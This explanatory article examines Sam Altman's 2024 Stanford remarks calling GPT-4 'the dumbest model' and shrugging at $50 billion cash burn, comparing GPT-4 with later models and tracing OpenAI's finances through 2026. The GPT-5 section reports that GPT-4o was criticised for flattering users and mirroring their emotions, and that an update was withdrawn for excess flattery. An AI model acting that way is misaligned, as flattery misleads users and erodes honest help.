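# Sam Altman's 2024 Stanford talk: GPT-4 as "the dumbest model" and burning $50 billion a year

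## What Altman said at Stanford on 24 April 2024

Sam Altman is the chief executive of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. On 24 April 2024 he spoke to a class at Stanford University, and the technology press soon reported two of his remarks. He said that GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, was the dumbest model his listeners would ever have to use again. He also said he did not care whether OpenAI burned $500 million, $5 billion or $50 billion a year, as long as it eventually created far more value for society than that and found a way to pay its bills.

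Altman, Elon Musk and several others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. The work soon cost more than donors would give, so OpenAI added a for-profit arm that could raise money from investors. By January 2023, Microsoft had invested or promised a total of $13 billion, according to Kahn's *The inside story of ChatGPT* (2023). OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and more than a million people tried it within five days. ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a neural network that learns from an enormous body of text which words tend to appear together, and can then write essays, translate or produce computer code. OpenAI released one such model, GPT-4, in March 2023, and paying ChatGPT users were still using versions of it when Altman came to Stanford.

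OpenAI's stated goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which its Charter has defined since 2018 as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". That definition has proved hard to apply. OpenAI's contract with Microsoft once reduced Microsoft's rights when AGI arrived, so the two companies needed a more precise definition. Willison (2026) traces their attempts in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. At one stage AGI meant a system able to earn early investors about $100 billion in profit. Later, an expert panel was to check any announcement that AGI had been reached. The clause ended in April 2026. That September, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept", which Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, took to mean a marketing term. Altman justified his spending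 by saying that OpenAI was making AGI, but there was no agreed event that would show OpenAI had succeeded.

### The seminar and its date

The talk was part of the Entrepreneurial Thought Leaders seminar, a public lecture series that Stanford students can also take as a course. Altman had taken it before he dropped out in 2005. Ravi Belani, the adjunct lecturer who teaches the course, hosted the talk. More than a thousand people queued for a seat, according to The Stanford Daily's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman talks AI development and society* (2024). Belani asked questions for about 24 minutes, then let the students ask theirs. Both famous remarks come from a single answer to Belani that lasted a little under three minutes.

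Altman spoke at Stanford on Wednesday 24 April 2024, although some reports place the talk a week later. The student newspaper published its report online at 3:51 a.m. on Thursday 25 April and dated the talk to Wednesday, two days after Altman's 39th birthday. On stage, Belani also mentioned that the birthday had fallen on Monday. Stanford did not release the recording for a week, and Podcast Addict's *Sam Altman (OpenAI)* (2024) lists it under 1 May. Reporters who worked from the recording then dated the talk by its release. Hetzner (2024), in *OpenAI's Sam Altman doesn't care how much AGI will cost*, wrote on 3 May that Altman had spoken at Stanford "this week", and Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman promises "with a high degree of scientific certainty"* places the talk "earlier this week".

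### The exchange

Belani asked what Altman was wrestling with that nobody else was talking about, and Altman said it was how to build really big computers. Belani then said he had heard that GPT-3 cost $100 million to make and GPT-4 $400 million, with ten times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Altman did not confirm or correct this, but he agreed that the cost would keep growing with each model. When Belani asked whether it would keep multiplying, he said "Probably". Asked how OpenAI would find the capital, Altman replied that giving people very capable tools was valuable in itself, according to the transcript of Stanford eCorner's *The Possibilities of AI [Entire Talk]* (2024). He said somebody more business-minded at OpenAI probably worried about the spending, "but I kind of don't".

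Belani pressed him. OpenAI and ChatGPT were phenomenal, he said, but the company had "burned $520 million of cash last year". Did that not concern Altman, and where would the revenue come from? (The transcript of the university's short clip, Stanford eCorner's *Is Developing AI Worth the Money?* (2024), has "earned" in place of "burned", which turns the question upside down.)

Altman answered the compliment that ChatGPT was phenomenal by calling it "mildly embarrassing at best". He said GPT-4 "is the dumbest model any of you will ever ...", and added "by a lot". He used the line to explain why OpenAI sells products it is embarrassed by. Under a policy he called iterative deployment, the company releases imperfect models early and often so that society and its institutions have time to adapt, and so that OpenAI gets feedback on where a model works and where it fails. He said OpenAI would not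 be a good neighbour if it built AGI "in a basement" while the world walked along blindfolded. "AI and surprise don't go well together", he said. He acknowledged that something in the future might make the policy a bad one. By November 2026 he and Brockman were asking AI companies to agree on safeguards before each further step up in capability, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

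Altman then returned to the $520 million. He said he didn't care whether OpenAI burned $500 million, $5 billion or $50 billion a year ("I genuinely don't"), as long as it was on a path to "eventually" produce "way more value for society" than the money it burned and could "figure out a way to pay the bills". Belani had asked where the money would come from, and the remark about the bills was Altman's only answer. He finished by saying that making AGI would be expensive and "totally worth it".

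Belani gave no source for his figure. The nearest published one is a loss of around $540 million, which The Information reported in 2023, citing three people who knew the company's finances. If he meant that figure, he had the wrong year. "Last year" in April 2024 meant 2023, but the $540 million loss was for 2022, according to *ChatGPT creator OpenAI is reportedly earning $80 million a month* (Taylor, 2023). OpenAI took in only $28 million in 2022 but about $80 million a month by August 2023, so its finances had changed a good deal by the time Belani spoke.

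He had also described a loss as cash burn. Cash burn is the cash a company pays out in a period beyond what it takes in from its business. A net loss is an accounting result that can include large non-cash charges. For OpenAI the difference can be very large. It burned $340 million in the first half of 2024, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI investors face high risks, internal forecasts show*, when forecasts had its yearly losses tripling to $14 billion by 2026.

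Even the $540 million figure is a little doubtful. Kahn had seen company documents that projected a 2022 net loss of $544.5 million before stock options, with $416.45 million spent on computing and data, $89.31 million on staff and $38.75 million on other expenses. Those expenses alone add up to $544.5 million, so it seems nobody had subtracted the revenue of just under $30 million. Subtracting it gives a loss of about $515 million, which is close to Belani's number, though that may be a coincidence. Either way, half a billion dollars was a fair description of OpenAI's scale in 2022, and Altman seems to have built his series by rounding his host's figure and multiplying it by ten twice.

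### How the press trimmed it

According to the headline of Hetzner's report in *Fortune*, Altman doesn't care what AGI will cost. In the text, Hetzner kept the clause about paying the bills but left out the one about value for society without marking the omission, so a reader would think Altman's only condition was solvency. Hetzner also punctuated the rest so that it runs "pay the bills, we're making AGI". In the transcript, Altman doesn't care about the burn as long as the bills can be paid, but Hetzner's punctuation makes paying them read more like a condition on making AGI at all.

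On the university's own page for the video, STVP's *The Possibilities of AI [Entire Talk]*, the one-line description of the clip makes the opposite omission, mentioning the condition about value for society but not the one about paying the bills. The Stanford Daily and Analytics India Magazine printed both conditions.

The remark about GPT-4 was reported more accurately, though Windows Central reduced it to the claim that ChatGPT is now the dumbest it will ever be. That is a safer prediction than Altman's, because it would hold even if ChatGPT improved only slightly each year.

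### What else he predicted

Later in the talk, Altman said "with a high degree of scientific certainty" that GPT-5 would be a lot smarter than GPT-4. He used weaker wording for GPT-6, saying it "can be" a lot smarter than GPT-5. He thought OpenAI was not near the top of the curve, and that the gains would not be limited to one subject or test because the models would be smarter "in the general sense".

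Altman would not give a date for AGI, but he predicted "dramatically more capable systems every year" for many years to come. When Belani quoted Altman's old definition of AGI, software that matches a median human, Altman called it too loose to be useful. Asked what success would look like in 2030, he described a tool that was smarter than humans in many subjects and could write a complicated program, carry out research or start a business, in a world where daily life went on much as before.

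Altman was more tentative about the economy. He could imagine OpenAI building PhD-level intelligence in every field and then seeing "no change in global GDP growth for like years afterwards". He found this strange and said it had not been his original intuition. He was describing only a possibility, so later GDP growth could not prove him right or wrong.

### What would count as a fair test

The GPT-4 remark is a forecast, and three of its phrases can bear more than one meaning.

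"Dumbest" might mean scoring lower on benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models. It might also mean being less able to finish real work or less impressive to the user. Altman said later models would be smarter in general rather than on one particular test, which supports a broad comparison. A single benchmark result therefore could not refute or establish his forecast, whether GPT-4 beat a later model or lost badly to it.

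Altman's claim concerns the models people "have to use", and the most natural candidates are the standard models in the main chatbots. It doesn't rule out new models weaker than GPT-4. Companies release small, cheap models all the time, and some are bound to be worse. Taken very literally, the remark was already doubtful that day, since the free version of ChatGPT still ran on the older, weaker GPT-3.5. Customer-service bots that run on cheap models raise the same difficulty today. It seems fairer to take Altman as talking about the best model a company offers ordinary users at a given time, and to note the free and cheap ones separately.

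"By a lot" can be read in two ways. In ordinary English, someone who is the shortest in the class by a lot is much shorter than the next shortest person. On that reading, the very next model his audience had to use needed to be far better than GPT-4, and a modest upgrade in the following months would have proved the forecast wrong. The looser reading is that GPT-4 would come to look feeble beside later models, whatever the size of the first step. Most people probably heard it that way, and it fits Altman's talk of large gains year after year. The stricter reading fits the grammar better, so both are worth checking. Because he said "ever", with no end date, later models can contradict the forecast or continue to support it, but they cannot settle it.

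Altman said he did not care how much money OpenAI burned, so this remark can't be judged as a forecast. If OpenAI had gone on burning $500 million a year for a decade, he would have been neither right nor wrong, and nobody else can verify that he really did not care. Though he gave the Stanford class no estimate, he may well have expected large sums. The Information had reported a year earlier that he was privately talking of raising as much as $100 billion, which would cover two years at $50 billion a year, the highest figure he mentioned.

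Readers can still check whether cash burn reached the sums he named and whether his conditions hold. Cash burn is the proper measure because both men used the word "burn". Total costs, meaning everything a company records as spent on its operations before subtracting revenue, would be a much easier test to meet. A company can spend $50 billion in a year and burn very little if its customers' payments cover most of it.

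The condition about value has no deadline, since Altman said "eventually", and it requires only that OpenAI be on a path towards that result. It also concerns value to society, which OpenAI's revenue does not measure. Much of the value people get from a free chatbot is not reflected in any payment, so part of the evidence has to come from estimates of consumer surplus, the amount by which a product is worth more to its users than they pay for it. If economic growth were flat, as in Altman's scenario, most of the evidence might have to come from these estimates.

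"Pay the bills" is the plainer condition, but it also has a loose and a strict sense. OpenAI meets the loose one as long as investors and lenders keep supplying cash, but to meet the strict one it has to cover its costs from what its customers pay.

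## How GPT-4 compares with the models people used afterwards

On the day of the talk, GPT-4 cost ChatGPT users $20 a month, and those who didn't pay had GPT-3.5. On 13 May 2024, 19 days after the talk, OpenAI released GPT-4o, a faster model that it also began to offer free users, up to a limited number of messages. Free users who hit the limit dropped back to GPT-3.5 until 18 July, twelve weeks after the talk, when a small, cheap model called GPT-4o mini replaced it. People could also use GPT-4 for free at the time through Microsoft's Copilot chatbot.

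GPT-4 stayed in ChatGPT until 30 April 2025, when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-4o. Developers could use it for longer through the API, which lets other companies' software call OpenAI's models. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the original March 2023 version shut down on 26 March 2026, and the June 2023 update, gpt-4-0613, was due to follow on 23 October. By mid-November, gpt-4-0613 was no longer on OpenAI's list of upcoming shutdowns, although models due to close in December were still there. It therefore seems to have shut down as planned, leaving GPT-4 available from OpenAI only to customers who have arranged dedicated capacity, which OpenAI sometimes allows.

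### What the scores show

Most tests from 2023 are useless for comparing GPT-4 with current models because the newer models get nearly every question right. Three measures cover a longer span.

GPQA is a set of multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Specialists wrote them to be hard to answer even with a web search, and guessing scores 25%.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines results from many benchmarks into one number. Epoch AI statistically estimates how hard each benchmark is and gives more weight to the informative ones. It set the arbitrary scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released two months after the talk, a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. In theory, a ten-point gain should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. Developers can train their models to do well on the benchmarks, and this weakness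 also affects the index.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

| Model | Released | GPQA | Epoch Capabilities Index | Time horizon (METR's original tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 35.7% | below 130 | 5 minutes |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 53.6% | – | 9 minutes |
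| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 85.7% | 150 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | – | 166 | – |

A dash marks a missing figure. The GPQA scores are OpenAI's own, and the index score for GPT-6 Astra comes from Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*.

GPT-4 comes last on every measure in the table. Altman was plainly right on the looser reading of "by a lot", which only requires that GPT-4 eventually look feeble beside later models. GPT-4 answered about one in three GPQA questions correctly, and GPT-5 answered six in seven.

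Altman's claim holds up less well on the stricter reading, that the very next model had to be far better. In April 2024 subscribers were using a revised version of GPT-4 called GPT-4 Turbo, which scored 48% on GPQA. GPT-4o beat it by less than six points. On METR's tasks, the revised GPT-4 of November 2023 had a time horizon of about 9 minutes, the same as GPT-4o's. A student who paid for ChatGPT and switched to GPT-4o in May got a faster and somewhat better model, but calling the old one dumber "by a lot" would be a stretch. The large gains began that autumn with reasoning models, which write out long workings before they answer.

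GPT-4 was no longer the best model available when Altman called it dumb. It had led Epoch AI's index for about a year, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it in early 2024, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. The lead has changed 17 times since then, and the typical leader has lasted about seven weeks. Later releases, several of them from OpenAI's competitors, have been smaller advances than GPT-4 was, but together they have left it far behind.

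### From five minutes to 27 hours

METR's latest time horizons show the largest gap between GPT-4 and later models. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that public models have horizons of up to 27 hours. GPT-4's horizon was 5 minutes on METR's original tasks and 4 minutes on a larger set that METR adopted in January 2026. A 27-hour horizon is between 320 and 410 times as long.

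A time horizon measures how difficult a task is by how long it takes a person, not how long the model runs. To find it, METR gives a model software tasks of many lengths, fits a curve to its successes and failures, and finds the length at which the predicted success rate is 50%. The tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares the human times to those of a new hire or a freelancer, who would be slower than someone who already knew the project.

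The 27-hour figure also comes from a different set of tasks. METR warned in May that its older set gave unreliable results above 16 hours, so it had to build a set with harder tasks. Timing people on such long tasks is expensive. Even in the January set, METR (2026) measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the times in the November set are mostly estimates too.

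*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis of METR's data, finds that a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the error made GPT-4's horizon too short and the newer models' horizons too long, the true ratio between them would be about five times smaller. The newer models would still be ahead by a factor of 60 or more.

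A subtler problem is that equal multiples of time do not mean equal gains in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed the results for 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking a person 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking 2 minutes. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with length. GPT-4's horizon falls within the 2-to-30-minute range, so going from 5 minutes to 30 required little gain in ability. The remaining increase, from 30 minutes to 27 hours, is still a factor of 54.

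Another complaint is that METR's tidy tasks make the newer models look more capable than they are. Faisal reports an estimate by the writer Ramez Naam, based on data that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published about their own employees' work. Naam estimated that OpenAI's models had a horizon of about 16 minutes on that work if they must succeed 80% of the time, while extrapolating METR's chart gave a figure 41 times higher. This is a serious reason for caution in predicting when AI will replace office workers. But GPT-4 still looks weak by comparison, since its horizon at 80% success was 37 seconds even on METR's tidy tasks.

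GPT-6 Astra's gains don't seem to come only from writing out more reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* tested the model without letting it write out any reasoning ("CoT" means chain of thought), and its time horizon was still probably between 15 and 40 minutes. The tasks were different again, and Astra did so well on them that the estimate is rough.

### Looking for something dumber

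Altman's forecast is most likely to be wrong about cheap models. GPT-4o mini is the obvious possible counterexample, because OpenAI switched free users to it whenever they ran out of GPT-4o messages.

In OpenAI's launch figures, GPT-4o mini beat GPT-4 on four of the six text tests with scores for both models. It did better on GPQA (40.2% against 35.7%), two sets of mathematics problems and a set of short programming exercises. It did worse on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects (82.0% against 86.4%), and narrowly worse on DROP, a reading test that involves some counting and arithmetic (79.7 against 80.9). MMLU depends heavily on factual knowledge, and a small model has fewer parameters in which to store facts. GPT-4o mini may well have given a worse answer than GPT-4 to a question about an obscure point of law.

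GPT-4o mini is an exception to the literal claim, but a small one. Free users who hit the limit didn't strictly have to use it, because they could wait a few hours, pay or open another company's chatbot. Free users of ChatGPT had also never had GPT-4, so for them GPT-4o mini was an improvement on GPT-3.5.

OpenAI's later "nano" models were cheaper still. GPT-4.1 nano, released in April 2025, scored 80.1% on MMLU, again below GPT-4, but beat it on GPQA with 50.3%. Four months later, GPT-5 nano scored 71.2% on GPQA, twice GPT-4's score. OpenAI sold both models to developers but did not offer them in ChatGPT. It will shut down GPT-5 nano on 11 December 2026 and GPT-4o mini on 14 January 2027, and now recommends GPT-6 Luna as a replacement for either.

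GPT-4 more easily beats models that run on phones. Microsoft's Phi-3-mini, released the day before Altman's talk, scored 69% on MMLU. The three-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.2, released that autumn, scored 63.4% on MMLU and 32.8% on GPQA, below GPT-4 on both. Hardly anyone needed to use these models, since a phone with internet access could reach a better one.

Some people use weak models without choosing them. From late 2024, iPhones could summarise notifications with a small model that ran on the phone, and it garbled BBC headlines badly enough that Apple suspended the summaries for news apps in January 2025. Owners could switch that feature off, but a customer stuck with a company's support bot has to use whichever model the company picked, and it may be weaker than GPT-4. Companies usually don't say which model they use, and nobody outside them knows how common such cases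 are. Cases like these almost certainly make Altman's forecast false on its most literal reading.

### GPT-5 and the people who wanted GPT-4o back

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and simultaneously removed the older models from ChatGPT. In ChatGPT, GPT-5 combined a fast model with a slower reasoning model, and software chose between them for each question. That software failed for part of the first day, and Altman said afterwards that this had made GPT-5 seem "way dumber".

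Many subscribers complained instead that they missed GPT-4o, and OpenAI soon restored it for paying users. OpenAI (2026) later said that some of them had wanted more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to the new model, and that they preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth. The company said it had used their feedback to shape the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, when only 0.1% of users were still choosing it each day. If that share counts free users, who could not choose GPT-4o, it understates how attached subscribers were to the model.

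These users were judging GPT-4o as company or as a writing partner, not claiming that it was better at the kind of science questions GPQA tests. VentureBeat quotes one explanation from a critic of GPT-4o, named as Terre, who argued that training on human ratings had left the model prone to flattery and to mirroring users' emotions. He saw the campaign to save it as a sign of the problem, since people will defend a model that pleases them this well when its maker tries to retire it. His argument has some support, since OpenAI had withdrawn an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become too flattering.

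But flattery can't explain all of it, because developers made similar complaints about models that nobody thought of as friends. When OpenAI announced its 2026 shutdowns, a customer in the forum thread *Deprecation notice* objected to losing custom versions that people had spent a lot of time tuning. Another said that for some users GPT-5.1 was a "proven assistant behavior" that its successors had not fully preserved. OpenAI had removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT in March 2026, four months after its release, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. People who have built a routine or a product around a model want it to keep behaving the same way, and even a more intelligent replacement can break what they built.

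Altman correctly predicted that later models would be more capable than GPT-4. Calling it the "dumbest" model was safer than calling it the "worst", which would have implied that everyone would like the later models more.

### The forecasts for GPT-5 and GPT-6

Altman had been most confident about GPT-5, but many people found it disappointing when it came out. One was the AI safety researcher ryan_greenblatt (2025), who wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that he had seen reasonable arguments that time horizons might reach 8 hours by then. He judged that progress in 2025 was somewhat faster than before but included no very large jump, even though companies had trained several models much bigger than GPT-4.

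METR's measurements support Altman's claim. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) compares GPT-5's time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes with 1 hour 32 minutes for o3, OpenAI's reasoning model from that April, and 1 hour 50 minutes for Grok 4, the previous record holder. GPT-5's horizon was about 50% longer than o3's and 25% longer than Grok 4's. At 80% reliability, the record rose from 20 minutes to 25.

GPT-5 looks like a very large advance when compared with GPT-4. Epoch AI found that GPT-5's time horizon was 25 times as long as GPT-4's, while GPT-4's had been 36 times as long as GPT-3's. It also found large gains on the benchmarks of the day, though it chose ones that the earlier model had struggled with and acknowledged that the comparison was partly subjective.

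Both sides can be right, because they compare GPT-5 with different earlier models. OpenAI had released several reasoning models between GPT-4 and GPT-5, so people who followed the field had already seen most of the improvement, but most users hadn't. Altman said that before GPT-5 fewer than 1% of free users, and 7% of subscribers on the main paid plan, used a reasoning model on a given day. Everybody else went from GPT-4o to GPT-5, a gain of 32 points on GPQA. Altman's forecast was relative to GPT-4, and on that basis it came true.

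His more cautious forecast for GPT-6 has also come true. GPT-6 Astra scores 166 on Epoch AI's index, 16 points above GPT-5. When Epoch AI launched the index, a five-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon. If that still holds, 16 points is a little over three doublings, which would take GPT-5's horizon from 2 hours 17 minutes to about 21 hours. METR's figure of up to 27 hours is fairly close, given how rough both numbers are.

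The size of the improvement again depends on which earlier model is used for comparison. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier 2026 model, scored 162, so the new version gained only four points. Astra took the overall lead mainly through mathematics, as Lee shows, and it trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on software engineering.

The evidence for his forecast of gains across all subjects is more mixed. Much of the measured progress is in mathematics, programming and other work with answers that a computer can check. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models some of Epoch AI's own work, and none met the group's standard for an employee, not even the two that top its index. Faisal reports a similar result from METR, which asked models to design tests of AI that its staff could use. None of the designs was good enough, but the best model was borderline. A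 year earlier, every model had fallen clearly short. Judgement seems to be improving too, but more slowly, and METR has too few tasks of this kind to estimate the rate.

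## How much cash OpenAI has burned each year

Altman spoke of burning $500 million, $5 billion or $50 billion a year. OpenAI burned about $2 billion in 2024 and about $8 billion in 2025, so it has passed the first two figures. It expects to burn $45 billion in 2026, a little short of the third, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). Some news reports give much larger figures, usually because they use "burn" to mean total costs or a loss.

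### Four ways to measure 2025

OpenAI's 2025 accounts show how much these measures can differ. According to audited figures published in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron, 2026), OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and total costs of $34 billion, leaving an operating loss (total costs minus revenue) of $20.92 billion. The costs included $19.18 billion for research and development, $7.5 billion for the direct cost of serving customers, $5.73 billion for sales and marketing, and $1.57 billion for administration.

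The net loss was far larger because it included a charge of $41.55 billion that used no cash. Until late 2025, OpenAI's investors held rights that could convert into shares, and American accounting rules treated those rights as a debt. Whenever OpenAI's valuation rose, the debt grew and OpenAI had to record the increase as a loss. With the charge and some smaller items, the net loss came to $60.35 billion. Of this, $21.82 billion is attributed to other owners of parts of the business, which leaves the $38.53 billion that most newspapers reported.

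The Financial Times's *OpenAI spending hit $34bn last year ahead of planned IPO* (2026) cites a person familiar with the accounts who said the charge should not recur after OpenAI's restructuring. But The Decoder's *OpenAI tripled revenue to $5.7 billion in Q1* reports that OpenAI recorded another $12.4 billion for revaluing investors' rights in the first quarter of 2026, so the net loss is still a poor guide to what OpenAI spends.

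Cash burn in 2025 was about $8 billion, nearly $13 billion less than the operating loss. The Financial Times' source got the same figure by excluding the big charge, share-based pay and computing credits from Microsoft. When OpenAI pays staff in shares, it records a cost but spends no cash. Using Microsoft's credits to pay for computing has a similar effect. OpenAI's costs included $17.2 billion for Microsoft's services, half of the total, so credits could have made a large difference. OpenAI also owed Microsoft $3.64 billion at the end of the year, some of it probably for services already counted as a cost.

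Neither Zitron nor the Financial Times says how much each item contributed, but figures for the first quarter of 2026 allow a rough estimate. OpenAI had an operating loss of $9.3 billion that quarter and burned $3.7 billion in cash. Share-based pay was just over $2.3 billion, about two-fifths of the difference. If the proportion was similar in 2025, share-based pay accounted for a little over $5 billion of the gap between that year's operating loss and cash burn. Most of the rest would then be credits, unpaid bills and customers' advance payments.

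These costs are real even when OpenAI spends no cash, because shares given to staff reduce everyone else's stake and credits run out. But cash burn still fits Altman's words best, since his condition about paying the bills is also about cash.

The operating loss could reasonably be used instead of cash burn, because Altman built his series on Belani's $520 million, which was probably a loss for 2022. The figure for 2025 would then be $21 billion rather than $8 billion. The choice matters much less for 2026, because the two figures are likely to be within a few billion dollars of each other.

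### Headlines that mix them up

*OpenAI’s $34 Billion Burn* (Landes) calls OpenAI's total costs for 2025 its burn. The headline of a Chinese report, *OpenAI去年烧钱340亿美元，预计净亏损385亿* (赵, 2026), does the same, although its text correctly separates the costs, the losses and the $8 billion cash burn. Both headlines overstate the burn about fourfold because they include costs that OpenAI didn't pay in cash and don't subtract the $13 billion it earned. *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026) avoids the problem by using "spent".

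The Decoder's *OpenAI burned through $1.22 per dollar earned* uses "burned" to describe a loss. The $1.22 is OpenAI's adjusted operating loss per dollar of revenue in the first quarter of 2026, which excludes share-based pay and some other items. OpenAI burned about 65 cents in cash per dollar of revenue that quarter.

The opposite mistake, treating cash burn as total spending, makes OpenAI's spending look lower than it is. In September 2025 The Information reported that OpenAI expected to burn $115 billion through 2029. Wong (2025) presented this figure as total spending in *OpenAI says spending to rise to $115 billion through 2029*, but also reported that OpenAI expected to spend more than $150 billion on computing alone from 2025 through 2030.

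### The figures from 2022 to 2026

In this table, "reported" marks figures that journalists got from documents or unnamed sources, and "forecast" marks OpenAI's own expectations. The calculations for the two 2026 estimates are below. The burn figures for 2024 and 2025 come from The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast* (2026), and the 2026 revenue forecast comes from Dina's *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (2026).

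| Year | Revenue | Total costs | Operating loss | Net loss | Cash burn | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $28 million (reported) | $544.5 million (forecast) | – | about $540 million (reported) | – | Taylor; Kahn |
| 2023 | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| 2024 | $3.7 billion (audited) | $12.48 billion (audited) | $8.78 billion (audited) | $5.09 billion (audited) | about $2 billion (reported) | Zitron; The Decoder |
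| 2025 | $13.07 billion (audited) | $34 billion (audited) | $20.92 billion (audited) | $38.53 billion (audited) | about $8 billion (reported) | Zitron; The Decoder |
| 2026 | about $35 billion (forecast) | about $84 billion (estimate) | about $49 billion (estimate) | – | $45 billion (forecast) | Dina; The Information |

Zitron's audited figures cover only 2024 and 2025, and The Decoder's cash burn figures also start in 2024, so neither source covers 2023. The net loss for 2024 looks unusually small next to the operating loss because OpenAI assigned $3.74 billion of the loss to other owners in its accounts. Zitron could not tell how OpenAI arrived at that split.

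OpenAI has not published its total costs for 2026, but each quarter's costs so far equal its revenue plus its operating loss. The first-quarter figures come from The Decoder, and the second-quarter loss comes from Outlook Business' *OpenAI's Q2 revenue rose 18% sequentially to $6.7 billion*. The latest revenue figure comes from The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. The adjusted losses for the second and third quarters come from Dina (2026), *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*.

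| 2026 | Revenue | Operating loss with share-based pay | Total costs | Adjusted operating loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | $5.7 billion | $9.3 billion | $15.0 billion | $7.0 billion |
| Second quarter | $6.7 billion | $12.3 billion | $19.0 billion | $10.1 billion |
| Third quarter | $10.0 billion | $13.5 billion | $23.5 billion | $10.9 billion |
| Nine months | $22.4 billion | $35.1 billion | $57.5 billion | $28.0 billion |

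OpenAI needs fourth-quarter revenue of nearly $13 billion to reach its forecast of $35 billion for the year. If its quarterly operating loss, including share-based pay, stays at $13.5 billion, the year's total costs will be about $84 billion and its operating loss about $49 billion. Both estimates are probably a little low, since the loss has grown every quarter this year.

### How the forecast for 2026 rose

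Early in 2025 OpenAI expected to burn about $8 billion in 2026, and it has since raised that forecast three times. The table also shows its forecasts for 2027 and for 2026 through 2030. In the first three rows, the five-year figure is the sum of the yearly forecasts that The Decoder lists.

| Forecast made | Burn in 2026 | Burn in 2027 | Total burn, 2026–2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | $8 billion | $20 billion | none (a $14 billion surplus) |
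| Autumn 2025 | $17 billion | $35 billion | $69 billion |
| Early 2026 | $25 billion | $57 billion | $179 billion |
| May 2026 | – | – | about $305 billion |
| July 2026 | – | – | $278 billion |
| December 2026 | $45 billion | $40 billion | – |

The May and July figures come from Stan (2026), *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, which points out that the July forecast was better than May's. It was still about $100 billion worse than the forecast from the start of the year.

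Computing costs caused the earlier increases. By autumn 2025 OpenAI expected ChatGPT's revenue to grow faster than previously forecast, but it expected computing and data centre costs to rise even faster. The Decoder reports that the daily cost of running OpenAI's models quadrupled over 2025. Demand exceeded OpenAI's plans, so it had to buy extra computing capacity at short notice and at higher prices. For 2026 it planned to spend $32 billion on training models, more than the $30 billion it then expected in revenue.

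The largest increase in spending came in the second half of 2026. In *OpenAI Is Burning $45 Billion This Year, 80% More Than It Planned*, Ehsan (2026) attributes the increase to infrastructure, a custom chip called Jalapeno, a forthcoming consumer device and tougher competition. OpenAI has not confirmed the $45 billion figure.

Weak sales can't explain the higher burn, because OpenAI raised its revenue forecast from $30 billion to about $35 billion over the same period. If it had kept to its spending plan, the extra revenue would have cut the burn to about $20 billion, so it must be spending about $25 billion more than it planned in February. Some of the new revenue was probably expensive to win, too. Dina reports that aggressive price cuts and a bigger push into AI agents helped sales recover, and lower prices leave less money to cover computing costs.

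OpenAI also seems to be paying for things that have not yet shown up in its losses. It burned $3.7 billion in the first quarter, so a total of $45 billion for the year leaves $41.3 billion for the other three quarters, or nearly $14 billion a quarter. Its adjusted operating losses for those three quarters will come to about $32 billion if the fourth is like the third. The remaining $9 billion or so likely includes equipment, because a company pays for servers when it buys them but spreads the cost over several years in its accounts. OpenAI may also be paying for computing in advance or settling older bills.

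Burn was less than a quarter of the operating loss in 2024 and under two-fifths of it in 2025, but it will be over nine-tenths in 2026 if the forecast and the estimate are about right. Documents that OpenAI gave investors in the summer of 2025 forecast burn at 57% of revenue in both 2026 and 2027, according to Fortune (2025). The latest forecast for 2026 works out at nearly 130% of revenue.

OpenAI now expects to burn $40 billion in 2027, $17 billion less than it expected in early 2026, on revenue of about $105 billion. Its combined burn forecast for 2026 and 2027 has risen only from $82 billion to $85 billion, so it may have brought some spending forward. But the lower 2027 figure depends on revenue tripling in a single year, and OpenAI's forecasts for its 2026 burn were far too low even a few months ahead.

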